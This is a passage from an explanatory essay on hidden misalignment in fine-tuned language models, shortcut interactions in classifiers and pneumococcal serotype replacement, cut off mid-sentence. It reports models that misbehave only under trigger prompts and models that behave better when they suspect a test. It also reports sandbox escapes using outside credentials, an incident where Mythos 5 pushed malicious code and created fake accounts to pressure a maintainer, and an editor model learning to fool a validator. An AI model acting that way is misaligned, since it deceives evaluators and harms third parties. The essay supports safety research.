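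An average over all conversations can hide behaviour like this. If 1 conversation in 100 used a code-like format, and the model was misaligned in 22.3% of those and never otherwise, its overall misalignment rate would be 0.22%. A programmer who always used that format would still get a misaligned answer in more than one conversation in five.

### Training on harmless examples afterwards

A developer who discovers emergent misalignment after training might try to correct it with more training. Wang's group had restored a model's alignment, as measured by the usual tests, by training it on a few hundred harmless examples. *Conditional misalignment* used up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat on models first trained only on insecure code.

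After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's misalignment was near zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python instruction, about ten times as high. The original model gave no misaligned answers with or without the instruction. The misalignment was almost gone, and what remained came mostly from two of the eight questions. But a rate that low is easy to miss. If each answer had an independent 0.41% chance of being misaligned, a test of 100 answers would include no misaligned ones about two-thirds of the time, even if the tester knew which instruction to use.

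The difference between contexts can be much larger. *Conditional misalignment* cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave ordinary safety training to models that had learned to exploit flaws in their grading. Misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. The safety training had used chat-like prompts, so it worked best in that setting.

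### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples in the training data but adds a prompt that permits the misbehaviour. McGrath reasons that a model which misbehaves with permission is only following instructions. The developer then removes the permission when the model is deployed.

The first study of emergent misalignment included a control experiment that trained models on requests for insecure code to use in teaching. These models seemed to stay aligned. *Conditional misalignment* repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When the questions also mentioned preparing material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

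In another experiment, every insecure coding example came with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Repeating this instruction later produced bad answers, as expected, but so did instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." These other instructions did not produce bad answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code. Misalignment rates across the instructions were as high as 31%.

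The triggers can be hard to guess. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model later gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies when the prompt used the same unusual format as the 90 questions. Inoculating the model by training it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most runs, but restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the behaviour, even though it means the opposite.

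These results varied a lot between training runs. With one loosely similar instruction, some models never identified as Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only instructions very close to that prompt brought it back. General misalignment changed much less than how often the models identified as Hitler. It was 11% without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the researchers restored the instruction.

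#### When less misalignment remains

Inoculation leaves less misalignment behind when the model trains on replies it wrote itself, called on-policy data. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. Under that instruction, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions were misaligned when another model had written the training examples, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. After training on its own examples, GPT-4.1 was unaffected by instructions that only resembled the original. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

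Including written reasoning in the examples also helped. The reasoning can make the excuse explicit, for example with a statement that the user wants a wrong answer. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the original instruction fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the examples included reasoning. But it still fell to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the empty markers around it. The reasoning itself therefore accounts for at most about 3 of the 15 percentage points, and the format or the way the examples were written may account for the rest.

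These two findings may partly explain why inoculation has worked better at Anthropic. MacDiarmid's group reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where models train on their own replies and reason before answering. Their tests left out the inoculation prompt, so those figures don't show what the prompt would have triggered. Exploiting flaws in grading, the behaviour they permitted, may also have been less associated with malice than insecure code is. *Conditional misalignment* covers only small-scale supervised fine-tuning, so its rates may not hold in a company's full training process.

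All three remedies still helped, often eliminating misalignment in ordinary conversation and usually reducing it when the trigger was present. In the original experiments with undiluted insecure code, GPT-4o's misalignment had reached 65% on prompts that resembled coding. The main danger is treating a clean result on the standard questions as proof that no misalignment is left.

### A change of context or a change of internal route?

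The experiments show that the remedies confined misbehaviour to certain contexts. They don't show that it moved into different internal representations, because the researchers tested only what the models wrote. The same internal direction may still produce the misalignment, but only when a prompt contains the trigger. The remedies also didn't penalise the models for being flagged by a detector, so training didn't reward them for evading one.

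Findings from studies of other models' internals are mixed. *Conditional misalignment* cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which broad and narrow misalignment had distinct linear representations, which makes it plausible that a remedy could suppress one and leave the other. But it also cites Lasnier and colleagues, who found that triggers that make a model switch languages acted largely through the parts of the model that already handled the output language. This suggests that a trigger can reuse an existing mechanism.

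A researcher could test this by measuring a known misalignment feature, such as the toxic persona feature that Wang's group found, with and without the Python instruction. They could then delete the feature to see whether the misalignment stopped.

A developer's immediate difficulty is knowing which contexts to test. The researchers knew what the bad training data looked like and could design cues to match. A company may not know that its data contain a few bad examples, and it can't try every possible prompt. *Conditional misalignment* suggests broadening the standard tests, though it says this probably won't reliably catch unknown triggers. As an alternative, it suggests tools that use the structure of the training data to search for unwanted behaviour.

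### What an audit of preventative steering found

Preventative steering is similar to inoculation prompting, but it adds a trait's direction to the model's activations during fine-tuning instead of using words. Earlier evidence for the method came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which showed that steered models kept their abilities. In November 2026, Tang and colleagues tested whether the method also changed how models respond to harmful requests.

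Steering only partly suppressed sycophancy and hallucination, even at the strongest setting. Coherence held steady or rose slightly, and MMLU scores changed by no more than 2.1 percentage points as the steering grew stronger. A developer who checked only ability and coherence would have seen almost no side effects.

The team measured harmful compliance with several benchmarks. HarmBench measures how often attempts to obtain harmful content succeed, and one part of XSTest measures how often a model complies with unsafe prompts. The table gives the rates without steering and with steering at its strongest setting. Lower rates are safer.

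| Model | Hallucination steering, HarmBench | Sycophancy steering, HarmBench | Sycophancy steering, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% to 4% | 20% to 14% | Slight rise |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% to 22% | 8.2% to 11.9% | 8.5% to about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% to 6% | 48% to 48% | 42% to 59% |

Hallucination steering had mostly favourable side effects, but the safety gains were incomplete. The two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of unsafe prompts on XSTest after their HarmBench rates had fallen almost to zero. Llama was safest on HarmBench at an intermediate steering strength, with a rate of 14.5%, and became less safe with stronger steering.

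Sycophancy steering had smaller and less consistent effects. Tang and colleagues single out Llama as the exception to the favourable pattern because its HarmBench rate rose by almost half. But that rise was only 3.7 percentage points, and Llama's XSTest rate fell. The larger Qwen model's 17-point rise on XSTest looks more serious, although each rise comes from a single training run. In every model, at least one benchmark improved while another got worse, so whether the method appeared safe could depend on which benchmark was used.

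It is still unclear whether preventative steering leaves behind misbehaviour that depends on context. Tang's team did not reword its tests to resemble the fine-tuning data, and *Conditional misalignment* did not test the method. This is worth testing because preventative steering, like inoculation prompting, supplies the trait from outside during training and then withdraws it.

### Suspicion of being in a test

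Being tested can change how a model behaves. Models increasingly recognise tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some may use it to appear safer or less capable than they are. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has urged caution about its own results on whether models sabotage safety research, partly because of evaluation awareness and partly because its tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

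The problem affects Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Before release, Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model isolated. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But the new model also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

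The simplest explanation for the improvement is that the new model is less inclined to break out of a sandbox. Another is that it is more inclined to behave well when it thinks somebody is testing it. Counting escapes can't distinguish these explanations if the model suspects a test in nearly every run.

Such a count might reveal little, because a low average is compatible with very different escape rates in the runs where the model doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 of every 100 runs and escapes in 3.1% of runs overall. If suspicion makes no difference, it also escapes in 3.1% of the runs where it suspects nothing. If it escapes only when it suspects nothing, all the escapes come from the remaining 4 runs in 100, and the rate in those is 3.1 ÷ 4, or about 78%. The two figures are real but come from different tests, so this is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2.

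#### How much suspicion changes behaviour

Anthropic also looked for evaluation awareness inside the model. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's internal signals connected awareness of a test to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

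cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. Awareness could have made the model more careful, or it could have affected something unrelated to safety, such as how much detail to give. The comparison with Opus 5.5 also gives no sign of a simple relationship. Awareness shaped a choice more often in Mythos 5.2, but Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate of sandbox-breaking, at 3.3%. This is weak evidence, since the figures come from separate tests and the models differ in other ways.

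Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being evaluated are more informative. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at the evaluation company Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Tests in which the models he described were highly aware would therefore make their behaviour look better than it was. His results predate Mythos 5.2, so the size of the effect in that model remains unknown.

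An incident with Mythos 5 shows that suspicion can accompany bad behaviour too. In July 2026, UK AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted.

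Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Believing that nothing is real may make a model less careful, or the model may be using that belief to justify an attack it would have made anyway.

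UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less in these simulations and more often said that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between two organisations over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both could contribute, and better training might itself have taught the models to recognise tests.

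None of this proves that Mythos 5.2 is concealing misbehaviour, which would mean behaving well only because it suspects a test. Frequent suspicion makes concealment harder to rule out, but a capable model might notice the artificial details of a test and still act as it would anywhere else. Anthropic asks for this in its written principles for Claude, which allow the model to point out a suspected test but encourage it to behave as if the consequences may be real. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that misalignment risk remained low.

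Training a model to stop voicing suspicion wouldn't solve the problem, because the awareness could continue without the remarks. Anthropic had already found that Mythos 5 did not always verbalize its awareness of tests. More realistic tests would help, as would comparing the same model's behaviour with its awareness raised and lowered. Until such comparisons exist, good behaviour when a model suspects a test is weaker evidence than it appears. Järviniemi's team recommends that evaluators still treat bad behaviour in those tests as important evidence of an alignment failure.

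## When does correcting one fault increase reliance on another?

When Tang and colleagues steered the larger Qwen model against sycophancy during training, it became less sycophantic but complied with more unsafe prompts. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem in image classifiers, where they can control each fault and correct one at a time.

The faults are shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data but fail elsewhere. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a model that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a model can score well by using the background, but it misclassifies a landbird beside a lake. Other models have diagnosed pneumonia from marks that identified the hospital.

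The training data doesn't rule out identifying birds by the background, because it contains only images and labels. If the task were to identify habitats, the background would be the right feature and the bird would be the shortcut. The survey reports that models tend to learn a shortcut when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the intended feature.

### Two shortcuts at once

Most early methods for correcting shortcuts assumed that the data contained only one. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested these methods on data with two shortcuts. They found that correcting one often made a model do worse on examples where the other was misleading.

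Each picture in their main dataset, UrbanCars, is a composite of a car, a background and another object beside the car. The model has to decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, the background matched the car's type in 95% of pictures. The object, such as a stop sign for an urban car or a cow for a country one, also matched in 95%. Neither matched in only 0.25% of pictures.

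After ordinary training, a model was 97.6% accurate on pictures with the same mix as its training pictures. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 points when only the object was, and by 69.2 points when both were.

The researchers then tried four correction methods that use labels for the shortcuts. When both shortcuts were labelled, every method narrowed both single-shortcut gaps. When only the background was labelled, all four narrowed the background gap, but the object gap grew from 11.3 points to between 13.6 and 36.4. When only the object was labelled, the background gap grew from 15.4 points to between 19.1 and 60.2.

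Some methods try to identify the shortcut without labels by training a model briefly and treating what it learns first as the shortcut. On UrbanCars, the result depended on when that training stopped. After one epoch, the model's answers matched the background in 82.6% of pictures and the object in 60.6%, but after two epochs both figures were about 71%. With the one-epoch model, two of these methods corrected mainly for the background, and the object gap grew. With the two-epoch model, the background gap grew instead.

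The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, many training pictures of cardboard cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture cut one model's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. When Li and colleagues trained a model to rely less on texture, the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 points without that training. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference is three pictures.

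The researchers' remedy trains a separate final layer for each kind of correction, and another classifier sets the weight of each layer for each picture. On UrbanCars, it reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method requires developers to know the types of shortcut in advance, and the researchers left a theoretical explanation of the effect to future work.

### A theory of partial coverage

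*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) later offered an explanation based on a simple model that adds up the evidence from several features. The core feature is the one developers want the model to use, such as the bird itself, and the others are shortcuts. Developers can cover a shortcut by editing the training pictures so that it no longer predicts the label, for example by giving every bird a random background. Training then gives that shortcut no weight.

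The theory sorts test pictures into groups according to which shortcuts are misleading. For each group in which the core is intact,

margin = core + uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label − uncovered shortcuts that disagree

and the model classifies the group correctly when the margin is positive. Each feature's strength depends on how well it predicts the label in training. In the main version of the theory, a feature that matches the label with probability p has a strength of ln(p/(1 − p)), so one that is right only half the time has a strength of zero.

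Suppose the core has a strength of 1, shortcut A 0.8 and shortcut B 1.5, meaning that they match the label in about 73%, 69% and 82% of training pictures. The table gives the margin for each group.

| Shortcuts covered | Neither misleads | Only A misleads | Only B misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | −1.3 |
| A | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
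| A and B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without any correction, the model fails only when both shortcuts mislead. When only B misleads, the margin is 1 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.3. Covering A removes the 0.8 and lowers this margin to −0.5. The worst-case margin, when both mislead, improves from −1.3 to −0.5 but is still negative, so the model now fails on two groups instead of one. If the developer covers only B, the model is correct on every group.

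In general, covering a shortcut makes the model wrong on a group if the shortcut was helping there and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's strength. The model is correct on every group once the core is stronger than all the uncovered shortcuts combined. A developer who covers the strongest shortcuts first can therefore stop before covering them all.

B's strength is 1.5 both before and after the developer covers A. With A covered, the model fails more often when B misleads, because A no longer offsets B. Its reliance on B need not have grown. This differs from serotype replacement, in which the strains a vaccine does not target become more common. A tester who measured only accuracy could easily confuse the two. To tell them apart, the tester would have to change B alone, before and after the correction, and compare how far the model's output moves each time.

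Alavi also analyses training data without noise. The same rule applies, but a feature's strength depends on its size instead of how often it is right. In this case, covering one shortcut does increase the shares of the model's weight on the other shortcuts and on the core, but by the same factor, so the balance between them stays the same.

Li and colleagues' UrbanCars results are consistent with the theory. When a method had labels for only one shortcut, accuracy on pictures where both shortcuts misled rose from about 29% to between 31% and 70%, even though the accuracy gap for the other shortcut widened. However, the wider gap doesn't show whether the model responded more strongly to the uncorrected shortcut or whether the corrected shortcut had just stopped offsetting that response.

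### Tests of the theory

Alavi first tested the theory on simulated data from 200 randomly generated problems with three shortcuts each. For every problem, the simulation covered one more shortcut from each possible starting point and recorded whether accuracy in each group rose, fell or stayed the same. The theory predicted the direction correctly in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. It predicted no change in many of these, so the 813 cases in which it predicted a fall are a harder test, and accuracy fell in 98.4% of them. The simulated data followed the theory's assumptions, so this agreement mainly confirms that the mathematics holds for finite samples.

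The result also depended on how many training examples were edited. When the simulation edited only half of them, 35% of the predicted falls occurred. A shortcut that originally matched the label 90% of the time still matched it 70% of the time, so its strength dropped from about 2.2 to 0.85 rather than to zero. It could still offset other shortcuts, but also still mislead.

Deep neural networks are a stronger test because they can combine features in ways other than simple addition. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small pictures that contained four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. Alavi did five training runs for each of the 16 possible combinations of covered shortcuts.

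Of 512 comparisons between groups, 72.5% showed a statistically significant change, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when the newly covered shortcut had been helping and another, uncovered shortcut was misleading. Accuracy in the group the model did worst on rose from zero to 70.9% with all four shortcuts covered, but averaged only 6.3% with three covered, because the animals were harder for the network to recognise than any of the shortcuts. Covering all four also reduced accuracy on pictures like those in training from 99.2% to 73.0%.

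One of the basic theory's predictions was that groups in which all the misleading shortcuts were already covered would not change when another shortcut was covered. Instead, they lost 8.5 points on average, mostly when the last shortcut was covered. The theory assumes that the core is intact in every test picture, but some animals were hard to recognise, and the network had been getting them right only because of the shortcuts.

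These experiments also measured how strongly the networks responded to each shortcut. Changing an uncovered shortcut moved the output by 5.27 on average, compared with 5.50 in networks with no correction. The scale varied between runs, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no general increase in reliance on the uncovered shortcuts.

In one run, however, the network clearly started to use a feature it had previously ignored. At first, changing the stripes moved the output by only 0.08, less than harmless edits such as added noise did. After Alavi covered the other three shortcuts and retrained the network, the same change moved the output by 2.97, more than ten times the effect of any harmless edit. The simple theory does not predict this. Correcting one fault can therefore expose another that was already there, as the theory describes, or lead the model to learn a new one.

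#### More shortcuts, and real photographs

In a test that added four more shortcuts to the cat and dog pictures, corrections did not carry over from one shortcut to another. When the correction covered the first four, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% in the groups of pictures where only the new shortcuts were misleading. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of those 15 groups and rose in none.

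Shortcuts were also harder to find when there were many. One test changes a single feature and checks whether the model's answer changes. With eight shortcuts, this test found nothing in three of five runs, because the seven unchanged shortcuts were usually enough to keep the answer the same. Measuring how far the output moved, even when the answer stayed the same, found all eight in every run. A test that changes one feature at a time and checks only whether the answer changes can therefore miss a fault when several features support the same answer.

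The effect was much smaller with real photographs. Alavi placed birds on land or water backgrounds and added a watermark as a second shortcut. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. These losses were small compared with the gains in worst-group accuracy, which rose from 66.5% with no correction to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered and 98.2% with both covered.

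### When the correction itself is wrong

An edit to a training example is supposed to change a shortcut feature and leave the core feature alone. Developers increasingly use generative models to make the edits and a second model, the validator, to reject bad ones. A validator can mistakenly accept an edit that turns a landbird into a waterbird but keeps the "landbird" label. Training on such examples makes the model rely less on the bird, which is the core feature.

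In the earlier example, covering only B leaves a margin of 0.2 on the group where A misleads. If about 9% of the accepted edits change the core, its strength falls from 1 to just under 0.8, the margin becomes negative and the model fails on that group. If both A and B are covered, neither counteracts the core, and up to half of the edits could be faulty before the model failed. More coverage therefore makes training less sensitive to the validator's mistakes.

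In the bird photographs, errors in the edits could quickly undo a correction. With only the background covered, a 5% rate of faulty edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, slightly below its level with no correction. With both shortcuts covered, it was still 85.9% at a 10% rate. Part of that loss came from an extra training term that rewarded the model for giving the same answer before and after an edit. When an edit replaced the bird, this term trained the model to ignore the change. Without the term, worst-group accuracy at the same error rate was 96.9%.

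The exact error rate a developer can tolerate is harder to predict. Alavi's initial calculations for the photographs gave limits of 10% with the background covered and 50% with both covered, which proved far too high. Alavi then lowered these to 3% and 21% because only 21% of the birds were waterbirds. The new limits match the results, but Alavi made the adjustment after seeing them. On the cat and dog pictures, accuracy declined gradually, with no clear limit.

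A validator is also vulnerable when another model learns to get edits past it. Alavi trained an editing model to find changes that would alter the classifier's predictions but that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, would still accept. On the cat and dog pictures, the editor learned to paint over the animal. CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that altered the cat or dog, and 92% of those that altered the bird in the photographs. This is the same problem as training a language model against a weak lie detector, because the editor was rewarded for any change that CLIP failed to reject.

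Alavi's correction procedure checks a sample of 50 accepted edits of each type and discards any type with too many errors. Removing this check lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.3% to 60.8% on cats and dogs and from 98.2% to 85.6% on birds. But the check was perfectly accurate in these experiments, because Alavi had built the pictures and knew which edits had changed the animal. A developer would have to rely on people or other models, both of which make mistakes.

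### How far this applies to language models

Neither Alavi nor Li's group studied dishonesty, sycophancy or other misconduct by language models. Alavi's theory describes a linear model whose shortcuts vary independently once the label is fixed, and most of the experiments used image classifiers. The experiments compared networks trained with different sets of shortcuts covered. In BLOCK-EM, by contrast, misalignment returned as training continued with the same features blocked, probably through directions the block didn't cover. Alavi's theory doesn't describe how a model finds such alternatives over time.

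The theory's main effect could occur in a language model only if two faults pulled in opposite directions. Suppose a user wants a model to confirm that a dangerous dose of a drug is safe. Sycophancy pushes the model towards agreeing with a strength of 1.5. Honesty pushes against agreeing with a strength of 1, and a habit of refusing anything medical adds 0.8, so the model declines by a margin of 0.3. If a developer trains away the excessive refusals, sycophancy outweighs honesty and the model agrees, although it is no more sycophantic than before.

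This example is hypothetical, but a developer could test for this effect by measuring each trait's influence separately before and after correcting one of them. If sycophancy's influence had stayed the same and the corrected trait had only stopped offsetting it, the developer would need to correct sycophancy as a fault that was there all along. If its influence had grown, the correction might have to change.

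Alavi's only experiments on text are closer to language models but still concern classification. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the test set, HANS, contains pairs on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. An automated method chose which kinds of rewriting to correct for. Correcting for its first choice, making the second sentence wordier, reduced accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 56.6%, but accuracy rose to 62.3% after the method added five more kinds. Correcting for all 12 available kinds from the start did at least as well as choosing among them, with the best version reaching 64.7%.

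The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), which covers shortcuts that language models use when they learn from examples in a prompt, lists interactions between several shortcuts as a subject for future research. According to the survey, the problem is likely to be harder when nobody knows what the shortcuts are. Alavi's theory explains part of the difficulty. If a core feature and a shortcut are both visible in the data, the same examples are consistent with either one being the feature developers want. On inputs where the two disagree, the better a model does if one is the core feature, the worse it does if the other is. Developers therefore need knowledge from outside the data to decide which feature to correct.

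## What replaced the vaccine strains of pneumococcus

In Alavi's image classifiers, the uncorrected shortcuts mostly kept their existing influence. By contrast, when vaccines suppressed some strains of the bacterium pneumococcus (*Streptococcus pneumoniae*), strains outside the vaccine became several times more common, and in many places about as many children carried the bacterium as before. Yet far fewer children became seriously ill, largely because the replacement strains were less likely to cause severe disease.

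### The bacterium and the vaccines

Pneumococcus lives in the nasopharynx, the upper part of the throat behind the nose, and is most common in young children. Its presence there, called carriage, usually causes no symptoms. Invasive disease begins when the bacteria reach a normally sterile part of the body, such as the blood or the fluid around the brain, where they can cause sepsis or meningitis. Because carriage comes before disease, a vaccine that prevents carriage also protects unvaccinated people, who then have fewer carriers to catch the bacteria from.

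Most pneumococci have an outer coat of sugar molecules called a capsule. Researchers have described more than 100 versions of it, called serotypes. The capsule largely determines how likely a strain is to cause invasive disease, and antibodies from the vaccine recognise it. Pneumococcal conjugate vaccines (PCVs) contain capsule sugars from a few serotypes, attached to a protein. PCV7, which the United States introduced in 2000, covers serotypes 4, 6B, 9V, 14, 18C, 19F and 23F. PCV10 adds 1, 5 and 7F, and PCV13 adds those three plus 3, 6A and 19A.

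PCV7's manufacturers chose the seven serotypes, out of 100, that caused the most disease. Before the vaccine, those seven accounted for 74% of invasive cases among children under two in England and Wales, according to *Pneumococcal carriage in children and their household contacts* (Southern, Andrews and colleagues, 2018).

### How untargeted serotypes spread

*Selective and Genetic Constraints on Pneumococcal Serotype Switching* reports that the PCV7 vaccine at least halves the rate at which children pick up the serotypes it targets. With fewer carriers, those serotypes also spread less among everyone else. A child who carries one serotype is less likely to pick up another, so removing the targeted serotypes leaves more children open to the rest. Untargeted serotypes that were already circulating then colonise more children, who pass them on.

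Wong, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the effect of social contact structure*, built a model of this process that sorts all serotypes into vaccine types and non-vaccine types. In the model, S is the number of people who carry neither, C_V the number who carry only vaccine types, C_N the number who carry only non-vaccine types, and C_VN the number who carry both. For a single age group, a person who carries neither picks up each type at the rates

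λ_V = βm(C_V + qC_VN)

λ_N = βm(C_N + qC_VN)

where β is how easily a contact leads to carriage and m is how often people meet. The term q is how infectious people who carry both types are with each one, compared with people who carry only that type. It is set at 0.5, so carrying both doesn't make a person more infectious overall. The full model adds up these rates over every age from 0 to 84. Its other terms are as follows.

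| Term | Meaning | Main value |
|---|---|---|
| k | Rate at which carriers of one type pick up the other, relative to people who carry neither | 0.5 |
| c | Share of people with both types who go back to carrying only one when they meet that type again | 0.5 |
| γ | Rate at which people clear the bacteria | Varies with age |
| VE | Reduction in the rate at which vaccinated people pick up vaccine types | 60% |
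| p | Share of children vaccinated at age one | 90% |
| α | Rate at which the vaccine's protection fades | 0 |

Suppose 30% of people carry only vaccine types, 20% carry only non-vaccine types and 10% carry both. With those shares as the C terms and βm set to 1, λ_V is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35 and λ_N is 0.25, so vaccine types spread faster. For a vaccinated child, the rate of picking up vaccine types falls to 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, while the rate for non-vaccine types stays at 0.25. Competition adds to the effect, because a child who carries a vaccine type picks up non-vaccine types at a rate of only 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Keeping that child free of vaccine types doubles the rate to 0.25.

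Wong's team gave both groups the same β, γ and k, so each group's share stays constant until vaccination begins. With contact patterns from 34 countries, the vaccine types' share of carriage among newborns, who were too young for the vaccine, fell by 95% within 3.8 to 6 years in the model. When only 50% of children were vaccinated, this took 4.9 to 7.8 years. Changing the strength of competition made little difference to the timing. In real data from four places, vaccine types generally declined slightly faster than in the model.

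A simpler model by Gjini (2017), in *Geographic variation in pneumococcal vaccine efficacy estimated from dynamic modeling*, shows what happens to total carriage. Let R₀ be the number of people a carrier would pass the bacteria to if nobody else carried them. The share of children who carry pneumococcus then settles at

1 − 1/R₀

which is 60% if R₀ is 2.5. Vaccination changes the mix within that 60%, perhaps from 40% vaccine types and 20% non-vaccine types to 60% non-vaccine types, but leaves the total alone. This result follows from the assumption that both groups spread equally well, so it is not independent evidence that replacement is complete. Of the six countries whose day-care data Gjini used, four showed no trend in total carriage, and it fell slightly in France and Hong Kong.

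Estimates of competition between serotypes also differ widely. Gjini's fits suggest that carrying one serotype cuts the chance of picking up another by 90% to 95%. *A mathematical model of serotype replacement in pneumococcal carriage following vaccination* (Bottomley, Roca and colleagues, 2013) puts the reduction at 37% in The Gambia.

Bottomley's group divided serotypes by how common they were, which let them forecast the order of replacement. When they simulated vaccinating every child with PCV13, common non-vaccine serotypes spread first. After about two years, these began to decline as people became immune to them, and rarer serotypes grew faster. Over ten years, carriage of vaccine types fell from 20.1% to 3.0% and that of non-vaccine types rose from 22.3% to 36.1%, so total carriage fell only from 42.4% to 39.1%. The group made this forecast before they had Gambian data from after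 the vaccine was introduced.

### Carriage in England before and after PCV7

England introduced PCV7 in September 2006. *Effect of Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination on Serotype-Specific Carriage and Invasive Disease* (Flasche, Van Hoek and colleagues, 2011) compares swabs taken from 382 children and family members in 2008 and 2009 with 3,868 swabs from 488 people in a similar study from 2001 and 2002. Carriage among children under five changed as follows.

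| | 2001/02 | 2008/09 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine types | 31.9% | 3.6% |
| Non-vaccine types | 15.3% | 45.3% |
| Any pneumococcus | 48.4% | 51.0% |

Across all ages, after adjustment for differences between the two groups, the odds of carrying a vaccine type fell by 93% and the odds of carrying a non-vaccine type rose to 4.4 times their earlier level. The odds of carrying any pneumococcus were 1.06 times as high as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.49. The study found no sign of a change in total carriage, though it was too small to rule out a moderate one. No single serotype became dominant, and the chance that two randomly chosen samples of the bacterium belonged to different serotypes rose from 91% to 96%.

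Some of the increase in non-vaccine types could be unmasking, the detection of serotypes that were already present but that earlier tests missed. Laboratories often identify only one colony from each swab, so they can overlook the rarer serotype in a child who carries two. Suppose 40 of 100 children carry a vaccine type, 10 of those 40 also carry a non-vaccine type that the test misses, and another 20 carry only a non-vaccine type. The test finds non-vaccine types in 20 children before vaccination and, if the vaccine removes every vaccine type, in 30 children afterwards, even though the non-vaccine types haven't spread to anyone.

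Unmasking can't account for most of the English increase. Non-vaccine types rose by 30 percentage points among the under-fives, while vaccine types fell by 28. For unmasking to explain that rise, nearly every child who carried a vaccine type before would have had to carry an undetected non-vaccine type as well. Flasche's team found multiple serotypes in only 0.10% of the earlier swabs. Their method misses many such cases, but Gjini lists a figure of only 14% even for Norwegian day-care centres, where researchers used more sensitive methods.

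### Why disease fell when carriage did not

Serotypes differ greatly in invasiveness, the chance that carriage leads to invasive disease. Researchers estimate it by dividing the number of invasive cases a serotype causes by the number of people who carry it. The number of cases is then

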